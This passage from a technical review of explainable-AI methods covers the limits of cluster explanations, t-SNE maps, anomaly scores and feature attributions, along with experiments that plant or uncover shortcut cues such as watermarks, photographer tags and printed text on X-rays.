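*Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) describes Iterative Mistake Minimization, a procedure for building these trees. It starts from finished clusters and their centres. At each step it chooses the question that makes the fewest mistakes, where a mistake is a point that lands on a different branch from its own centre. It stops when every branch ends with exactly one centre.

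Some mistakes are unavoidable when k-means clusters are explained by a threshold on a single feature. Suppose two clusters have centres at (0,0) and (2,2), and the first includes patients at (3,−2) and (−2,3), in standardised units. Both patients are closer to the first centre, at a squared distance of 13 against 17. But any threshold on the first feature that separates the centres puts the patient at (3,−2) in the wrong cluster, and any such threshold on the second feature misplaces the other patient. This happens because the k-means boundary between the clusters is slanted, and a threshold on one feature cannot reproduce it.

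Theorists measure the price of readability by dividing the cost of the best threshold-tree clustering by the cost of the best clustering of any kind. By 2023 they had largely settled how high this ratio can go. For k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up differences without squaring them, the price for *k* clusters is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

Restricting k-medians clusters to those a decision tree with single-feature thresholds can describe multiplies the clustering error by at most 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. With many clusters, no procedure can guarantee a much smaller factor. The worst-case factor for k-means is far larger. It grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters, and its proven upper limit grows only slightly faster. These are worst cases, and analysts can find the factor for their own data by computing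 the error with and without the tree restriction.

Users can adopt the tree as the clustering, which gives them an exact explanation of a somewhat worse grouping, or keep the original clustering and accept a readable explanation that is wrong for some points. How much those errors matter depends on the use. Lopes de Souza and colleagues studied clusterings that may leave a case undecided between groups, and let users state how tolerable each type of mistake is. Judged by those preferences, their trees gave a satisfactory explanation up to 93% of the time.

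### Maps that overstate clusters

Embeddings have too many dimensions to view directly, so researchers often flatten them into two-dimensional maps. A popular method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It converts the distances from each point into the probability that each other point is its neighbour. It then moves dots on a plane until their neighbour probabilities match those of the data as closely as possible. The dots often form tight, separate clumps, which are easy to take as evidence of distinct groups.

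Earlier proofs gave some support to reading separate islands in a t-SNE map as clusters, since clusters that are round and far apart in the data do produce separate islands. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that separate islands do not imply clear clusters, because for any data set with clear clusters there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible maps.

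The reason is visible in the formula for the probability that point *i* has point *j* as a neighbour, where *d* is distance and σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood:

p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

t-SNE converts squared distances into similarities using a fraction. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the similarities don't change. Suppose points are 1 apart within their group and 3 apart between groups. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes them 31.64 and 31.76 apart. The silhouette score, a measure of separation whose maximum is 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE computes the same similarities for both data sets, so its plots cannot distinguish them.

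Bergam and colleagues built an impostor of this type for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable. The order of each cell's neighbours was the same in both data sets, so the map does preserve some information, but it can't show how strongly the groups differ. The same property may also help t-SNE filter out noise in many dimensions, because such noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

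Very similar data can also give very different maps. The researchers took 200 points at equal distances from each other, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got strikingly different maps. In another experiment, they started with 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. After they added a single point at the centre, the map no longer showed two separate clusters.

t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. Whatever the data, a large t-SNE map cannot place a point further from the others than about 3.3 times the width they span on the map, unless that width is tiny. In practice the limit seems much tighter. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary cases. Principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, left most of the frauds separate.

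Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that keeping neighbours close and other points far apart typically takes more dimensions as the number of points grows, even when the clusters are distinct. A two-dimensional map will therefore usually misplace some neighbours, whichever tool is used to make it.

### A blind spot in anomaly scores

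An autoencoder's anomaly score is reliable only if a network trained on normal data rebuilds abnormal data badly. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, analyse when this condition fails. Suppose normal cases come in two types, (3,0) and (0,3), and a linear network learns to rebuild both perfectly. Because the network is linear, it also rebuilds their sum, (3,3), perfectly, so a case that resembles neither type gets an anomaly score of zero. No attribution can reveal the problem by dividing the score among the input features, because the score is zero.

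A non-linear network can avoid this, but ordinary training doesn't force it to, because training only requires the network to rebuild normal cases. A network with too little capacity fails in the opposite way, by giving high scores to normal cases. The more general results assume that a network always returns the closest output it can produce, which real networks only approximate.

### When an attribution is no better than guessing

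People can check a predictive model's output, but proofs also limit what an attribution can reveal about how that output arose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences are unsafe for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients: that a positive attribution for age means the score would rise if the patient were older, and that a zero means age makes no difference.

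As with Shapley values, the shares in these methods add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. Researchers usually count both properties as advantages.

Three small models show how the inference goes wrong. Each uses only age and scores a 50-year-old at 10. The reference group consists of 80-year-olds.

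| Model | Score near age 50 | Score at 80 | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises by 1 a year | 5 | +5 |
| B | Falls by 1 a year | 5 | +5 |
| C | Stays at 10 | 5 | +5 |

Being a year older would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, yet the attribution is the same for all three. The attribution correctly compares a 50-year-old with an 80-year-old, but it doesn't show how the score would change at 51. If model A's score instead returned to 10 at age 80, its attribution would be zero, even though age still affects the score around 50.

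The theorem extends this trick to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range in question. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are generally flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for linear models the attributions reveal the model's behaviour.

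Now suppose that someone tries to tell rising models from falling ones by looking only at the attribution. Sensitivity is their chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity is their chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model that gives them the most trouble. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for both, which already reaches this limit.

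This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such awkward models. The researchers therefore also consider a curve drawn at random from a family of very simple one-feature curves, and prove that under certain conditions the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at the case) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, but those tests were about single pixels, and few people would expect an attribution to get them right.

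Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival result. The theorem shows that the values alone could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

The proposed remedy is to decide on the question first, then test the model directly by changing the relevant features many times and running the model on each version. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that react noticeably to a small change, without any false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features. Even so, for a narrow question like whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark, direct testing seems better than an attribution.

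### No ranking that is faithful, stable and complete

Bilodeau's theorem concerns one finished model. Retraining the model raises another difficulty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as by the average size of their SHAP values across many cases. They require a ranking to be faithful, putting one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more; stable, staying the same when the model is retrained; and complete, deciding every pair with no ties.

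The proof needs one condition, called the Rashomon property after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For two correlated features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, training must be able to produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking then keeps that order for both models. But a faithful ranking of the second model must place the debt ratio above income, which is a contradiction.

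The argument is so short that its force depends almost entirely on whether its condition holds. There is good reason to expect the condition to hold when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. Swapping their roles in any model then produces a new model that is exactly as accurate but ranks the two features in the opposite order. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, so experiments are needed to determine how often rankings change in practice.

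The ranking of two features is unstable across retrainings only when they are both strongly correlated and similar in importance. In the credit example, Caraker and colleagues suggest that income could come out as the main driver in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt ratio in the other half, but they give no data for this. When they simulated the example with 25 models, the less common order appeared only 8% of the time, even though the two features had a correlation of 0.99. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never changed places, because one clearly mattered more.

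In another, more troubling simulation, they used 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason given depended on which of 25 models was used. But they found no unstable pairs in real data from Lending Club, a loan company.

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order in the importance ranking reversed in more than 10% of the models, and found at least one in 52 data sets (68%). The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones. The survey counted any such pair, including pairs far down the ranking, although the paper's introduction presents the 68% as cases where the most important feature changes. This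 is good evidence that full rankings are often unstable, but weaker evidence that the top feature often changes.

Fixing the random seed makes a ranking repeatable, though the ranking can still change with the training data. All 50 models gave identical rankings when the researchers removed the random choices from training, but the order of many pairs changed again when they instead trained each model on a different 80% of the same data.

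### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy: train many models, average the importance of each feature, and accept ties. If one model gives income and the debt ratio importances of 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 for both, and a report would list them as joint drivers of the decision. On simulated data, averaging 25 models cut reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%.

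Some pairs need more models than this. In a breast cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size swapped places in the importance ranking in nearly half of the single models. One measurement was slightly more important, so averaging eventually settled the order, but 25 models were not enough and it took 50. The average also describes what this type of model tends to learn from the data, which may not be what the deployed model learned. A bank that wants to explain its own model's decision still needs that model's attribution, preferably with a warning about the pairs that are likely to swap.

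Caraker and colleagues also derive bounds on how unequal the importance of two correlated features should be, but these require much stronger assumptions than the core theorem. For gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, they predict that the dominant feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on a feature, and that the first feature chosen captures everything the two share. At high correlations, the measured split ratios are mostly far smaller than predicted.

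| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, trees with one question | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, trees three questions deep | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, trees six questions deep | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The researchers checked both the core theorem and the formula in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This guarantees that the formula follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real trees. The researchers treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The core theorem uses none of these assumptions and holds whatever the ratio is.

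### Equally accurate models, different correlations

The same multiplicity limits what designers can anticipate. Return to the town where postcode and income match perfectly, and put both on the same scale, so that every resident has the same number for each. A credit model might compute

score = w × income + (1 − w) × postcode

Every value of *w* gives the same scores, so all these models are equally accurate on the training data and on any test data from the same town. But if someone with an income of 10 moves into an area with a postcode value of 2, the model with *w* = 1 gives them a score of 10, the model with *w* = 1/2 gives them 6, and the model with *w* = 0 gives them 2.

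Caraker and colleagues connect their theorem to earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, where models with equivalent scores on held-out data behave differently in use. A designer cannot tell from high accuracy on similar data which correlation a model learned, and so cannot predict what the model will do when one correlation holds and another doesn't.

To find out, a designer has to run the trained model on cases in which the features disagree, either collected from another town or made up. Before training, the designer can look for features that could stand in for each other, and sometimes the learning method determines how the model will weight them. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, would choose *w* = 1/2 in this town every time. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and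 drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. With boosted trees, the choice of feature may depend on the random seed.

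## Tests with correlations planted by the experimenters

To check whether an explanation method can reveal which correlation a model uses, researchers need a model for which they know the answer. They can make one by planting a false cue in the training data, such as a logo on most dog pictures and few cat pictures. They train a model, confirm that adding or removing the logo changes its predictions, and see whether the explanation method highlights the logo. A careful test also includes a model that does not use the logo, because otherwise a method that highlights every logo would pass.

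### The photographer's tag

The best-known case involved a cue that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well.

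The researchers used LRP to make a heatmap for each classifier, showing which pixels contributed most to its output. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision considerably but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The heatmap showed the researchers where to edit, but it was the edits that proved the older classifier relied on the tag.

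Lapuschkin and colleagues also proposed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters similar heatmaps so that a person can review them in groups rather than inspect thousands one by one. They used it to find a fault in the neural network too, which they had missed when looking through heatmaps by eye. They had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, as the network required. The network had partly learned to recognise aeroplanes from this padding, which was mostly plain blue in those pictures. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

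In both cases an explanation method led researchers to a cue they had not suspected. It is unclear how often this happens, because researchers can't count the cues they missed.

### When the investigator does not know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs to measure this. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one task, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

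To confirm that a model used a cue, the experimenters added the cue to pictures that the model had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class linked with the cue. They counted a model as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, the rate had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

When the investigator knew the cue, attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes, but they did less well with the blur. They also tended to highlight cues in pictures given to normal models, even though those models did not use the cues. TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction, also detected the visible cues, but the user has to think of the concept first.

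To test for unknown cues, the researchers explained the models' outputs on pictures without the cue and compared the results for the two types of model. No method reliably identified the faulty models. This test is hard for heatmap methods to pass, because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. The test is realistic for a hospital whose own X-rays have no tags, but less so for a collection like the horse pictures, where anyone who looked at a few dozen heatmaps would probably come across a tag.

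Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned people detect that a model relied on a false cue. Only TCAV helped the people who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods on unknown cues and reaches a more favorable conclusion, that some may be effective. The two conclusions may be compatible, because explanations of a faulty model and a sound one can differ measurably even if a person who has only the faulty model would see nothing odd in its explanations.

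### Cats, dogs and a watermark

A heatmap might highlight a watermark because the model relies on it, or just because watermarks have bright pixels and sharp edges. The horse case could not fully separate these explanations. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate them, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

They made three versions of the data, using a translucent white logo as a watermark. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the animal. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third version, no picture had it. They trained small neural networks on each version, using five random starting points for each of five ways of splitting the data.

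They measured performance by the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here is the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Someone who looked only at the watermark would reach 0.80 on the confounded pictures and 0.50 on the balanced ones.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
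| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the models trained on confounded pictures fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had learned to use it. The models trained on balanced pictures did equally well in all tests.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each picture they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark area got no more than its share, and 2 means that it got twice its share. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

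| Method | Trained on confounded | Trained on balanced | Trained on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (ignores the model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Every method highlighted the watermark whether or not the model had learned to use it, and the ratios were highest for models trained without watermarked images. In images without the watermark, the same area had ratios of about 1.0 to 1.2.

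Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these ratios each factor explained. Whether a picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (confounded rather than balanced) explained 3% or less. The ratios were consistently a little higher for the confounded models, but the difference was too small to help an investigator with one model and a few heatmaps.

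The edge detector in the last row compares each pixel with its four neighbours. It has no access to the model, yet its maps looked much like the attributions.

Edges are not the full explanation, though. The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained models were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The choice of reference is a likely reason. Gradient SHAP compared each picture with an all-zero picture, which is black on the usual scale and white on the reversed one. A pale watermark is far from black but close to white. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

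Another experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of models that had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when that link was removed. With every method except deconvolution, the importance assigned to brightness mostly followed the test picture's brightness, whatever the model had learned.

### What defenders of attribution can say

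An attribution is meant to show what affected an output, and that can include features that carry no information about the right answer. The models trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them (0.87 on the balanced test pictures, down from 0.90), so the unfamiliar logo probably disturbed their outputs. A model trained on balanced pictures may also have to detect the watermark to subtract it and classify the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues discuss this possibility, which statisticians call suppression. In both cases, a heatmap that highlights the watermark could be faithful to the model. It would still mislead someone looking for a false cue, because it would look much the same for a harmless model as for a faulty one.

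Another objection is that absolute values hide whether pixels' contributions add up or cancel out. Suppose a watermark consists of two pixels, which contribute +3 and +3 to the "dog" score in a faulty model, and +3 and −3 in a harmless one. The average absolute value is 3 in both models, so the ratio would not distinguish them, although the signed totals of 6 and 0 would.

The signs of heatmap values can be informative. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows heatmaps from a model trained to recognise smiles in pictures where a bold watermark usually went with smiling. For one unsmiling face, the mouth counted in favour of "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it, as expected from the planted correlation. The published results of the cat and dog experiment cover only absolute values, so it is not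 known whether signed totals would have separated the models.

The horse case is also hard to explain by bright pixels and edges alone. An edge detector would give the same map of a picture for any classifier, but LRP highlighted the tag for one classifier and the horse and rider for the other. Those two classifiers worked very differently, whereas Clark and colleagues tested only one design of small network, with default settings for the attribution methods. Tuning those settings might help, but they point out that tuning a method to find the right region requires already knowing where it is, and people searching for an unknown cue don't know that.

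These objections leave open whether attributions could be made to work better, but they do not justify the common practice of concluding that an object is a shortcut because an unsigned heatmap from one model highlights it.

### Repairing the model and testing it again

A more demanding test is to use an explanation to correct the model, then measure how it performs when the false cue no longer helps. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on five image collections. In four of them, they set up the data so that the false cue matched the class in up to 98% of cases, with only 1,000 pictures for training and tuning. The fifth contained pictures of ovarian follicles, and its false cue, size, occurred naturally. Larger follicles tend to be more mature, but size is not a valid sign of maturity.

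Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem, so the researchers divided the test pictures into four groups by class and cue, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, and averaged the accuracy of the groups. One smile classifier was right on 94% of its validation pictures, which had the same false correlation as the training data, but on only 51% of a balanced test set and 7% of its worst group.

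Two of the methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, do not use explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does badly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters pictures until the model changes its answer. If a judge decides that the right answer has not changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

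| Average group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, cue is a bold watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, cue is gender (one rare group) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumours, cue is the hospital's colour cast (one rare group) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles, cue is size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

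CFKD came first in six of the nine experiments, and the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. But after correction with CFKD, the smile classifier was still right on only 51% of the group it did worst on. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, and the tests used a model trained on balanced data as the judge in place of a human expert. Independent tests with real experts would be stronger evidence.

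The other four methods require labels showing which pictures contain the cue, and the results in the table assume that these labels are correct. Delzer and Bender also tried to get the labels from SpRAy. This worked almost perfectly for simple synthetic squares whose background brightness was the cue. For the smiles, only 20% of the 30 pictures that SpRAy identified as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged in that group, and for gender the researchers got no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps, knowing which cue they were looking for. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered the follicle classifier's score from 72.5% to 68.8%.

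The success of these corrections is therefore good evidence that people can often reduce a model's reliance on a cue they already know about, but much weaker evidence that an explanation method would have found the cue for them.

### Removing the cue from the data

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tested whether explanation methods can separate a cue from the rest of a picture. In separate experiments, they added a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature as a watermark to every handwritten 6 in the training data. They then removed the parts of each picture that overlapped most with the watermark, trained a new model on the edited pictures, and tested it on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class.

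The parts were pixels for LRP and patches or frequencies for other methods. The researchers' own method, DictXAI, describes a picture as a combination of a few stock shapes, such as pen strokes, plus a remainder. Models retrained after some of these shapes were removed came within 0.7 percentage points of models trained on clean data for all three watermarks. With several other methods, including Shapley values for patches, the retrained models did no better than the original on the stripe and the dotted line. Heatmaps of these retrained models suggested that many still relied on the watermark.

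In all these tests, the researchers supplied the watermark's location as a stand-in for human oversight. The results therefore measure how cleanly each method can cut out a known cue, and DictXAI's success does not mean it would have found the watermark unaided.

Retraining also addresses a problem with simpler tests, which delete part of a picture and check whether the prediction changes. The deletion itself can cause the model to make an error. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone relying on a simple deletion test would wrongly conclude that those parts were important evidence. SHAP and LIME can have the same problem because they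 also alter parts of the input.

Retraining a model on pictures with missing parts teaches it to handle them, but produces a different model from the one under investigation. Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation. They leave the original model unchanged and add a simple correction to its class scores, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs better match those for the full inputs. On brain scans, this improved the feature rankings from both LIME and SHAP. Those rankings also describe an altered model, though, because they include the effect of the correction.

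### Cues that nobody planted

Delzer and Bender found two cues they had not planted. In the tumour pictures, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar covering part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so a model could have used it as a shortcut. In the hair-colour pictures, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Both groupings counted as failures because the test was built around the planted cue, although an auditor might have wanted to know about them. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the backgrounds, so they could not measure how far the models relied on either.

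Success at finding a conspicuous planted cue is weak evidence that a method can find subtle ones. Experimenters usually plant one cue at a time and choose cues that they can insert, locate and label, such as a logo in a corner. Cues that are spread over the whole picture or made up of several weak signals don't suit this approach, and the results for blur and gender suggest that they are also harder to find. Clark and colleagues add that artificial lesions in medical images often stand out from their surroundings, which may make attribution methods look better in tests than they would be on real disease.

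A planted test also cannot show how many other false cues a model uses, because there is no complete list to check against. Testing the model on data from a different source can help, and it doesn't require an explanation method. If accuracy drops, as it did when the cat and dog watermark stopped being informative, something the model relied on has probably changed, even if nobody knows what it was. But the test will miss a cue that is also present in the new data, because that cue will not cause a drop.

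## Inspections of unsupervised models that seemed to work

In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Kauffmann and colleagues examined unsupervised models for X-rays, everyday photographs and factory inspection, all of which did well on ordinary tests. They looked for cues that the models relied on but nobody had planted. Some of their findings depend on heatmaps. Others come from changing the images and measuring the change in accuracy, so they hold even if one distrusts heatmaps.

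### Chest X-rays and printed text

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, a widely used image model, trained further on radiology images and their captions. It turns an X-ray into an embedding. Kauffmann and colleagues used it as a hospital might have early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. They took 342 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 193 of patients without it from a public GitHub collection with many contributors. For more negative examples, they added 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken at one hospital before the pandemic. They then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings.

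The COVID-19 classifier's class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on infected and on uninfected patients) was 88.6%, but its errors depended heavily on where an image came from. It classified all 45 NIH images in the test set correctly. On the GitHub images, its class-balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it flagged 10 of the 25 images of uninfected patients (40%) as showing COVID-19. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two sources.

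The researchers used BiLRP, which traces the similarity of two images to pairs of regions, to look for the reason. When PubMedCLIP represented two infected patients as similar, the similarity came mostly from text printed on both X-rays. The classifier can inherit this fault because its score is a weighted sum of a new X-ray's similarities to the training X-rays:

score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

Here k is the similarity, and θ is a constant. The weight αᵢ is positive or zero for infected training patients and negative or zero for uninfected ones. An X-ray's score therefore rises even if it resembles those of infected patients only because of its lettering. Heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted printed marks. On the NIH images, marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The X-rays of uninfected GitHub patients had different marks, which may be why the classifier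 so often classified these patients as infected.

This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by erasing the text. Clark and colleagues also found that heatmaps tend to highlight conspicuous marks, such as printed letters, whether or not a model has learned to use them. The classifier could instead have relied on another feature that sets NIH images apart, such as their contrast. In the training set, 2,552 of the 2,720 negative images (94%) came from the NIH, so any such feature would have helped to predict "no COVID-19". The accuracy figures therefore show that the classifier's errors depend on the source of the image, but the evidence that it used the text comes from heatmaps.

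Experiments on other COVID-19 classifiers make it more credible that the model used a cue outside the lungs. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites work by Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some models classified the images as well as before. Analysts can use BiLRP without knowing where each image came from, a practical advantage over comparing accuracy by source.

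### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues examined three general-purpose image models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, to see whether the problem was limited to X-rays. CLIP learns from captioned pictures on the internet. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Printed words and faces in a picture are useful for this because they often indicate which caption belongs to it.

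SimCLR learns without captions. The training program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it at random, shifting its colours and blurring it. The model learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. Barlow Twins also learns to match altered copies, but it uses a different method to keep the model from matching them trivially by giving every picture the same embedding.

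Random cropping favours whatever is in the middle of a picture. If each crop keeps half the width and half the height, every crop contains the exact centre, but only 1% contain a logo near a corner, 5% of the way in from both edges. A feature can't help the model match two crops of the same picture if it is missing from one of them, so training should favour a person in the middle over a logo in the corner.

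The researchers trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish 8 types of truck and 16 types of fish. For comparison, they included a network of the same design trained on labelled pictures. In the truck pictures, BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In the fish pictures, all three responded to the people holding the fish, CLIP mainly to faces and the other two to bodies.

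They then made each cue uninformative. For the trucks, they added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures. For the fish, they kept only test pictures that contained people and gave less weight to species with many such pictures. They also measured accuracy on fish pictures without people.

| Accuracy (%) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
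|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing even without the heatmaps. Only the logo changed, and CLIP was the only model to lose more than one percentage point. Its mistakes also fit the expected pattern, since 55% of them were other vehicles classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

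The fish result is weaker because it compares different pictures, not edited versions of the same ones. The model trained with labels, whose heatmaps highlighted the fish, also lost 2 points on the pictures with people and more than 4 on those without. Barlow Twins' drop of 7.5 points on pictures with people is large by comparison, but CLIP's drop of 2.7 points is not. SimCLR's drop was 3.6 points. In more than 70% of their errors on these pictures, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels. The accuracy figures support the heatmaps well for Barlow Twins, less well for SimCLR and hardly at all for CLIP. Editing the people out of each picture would be a better test.

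### Better pictures, more missed defects

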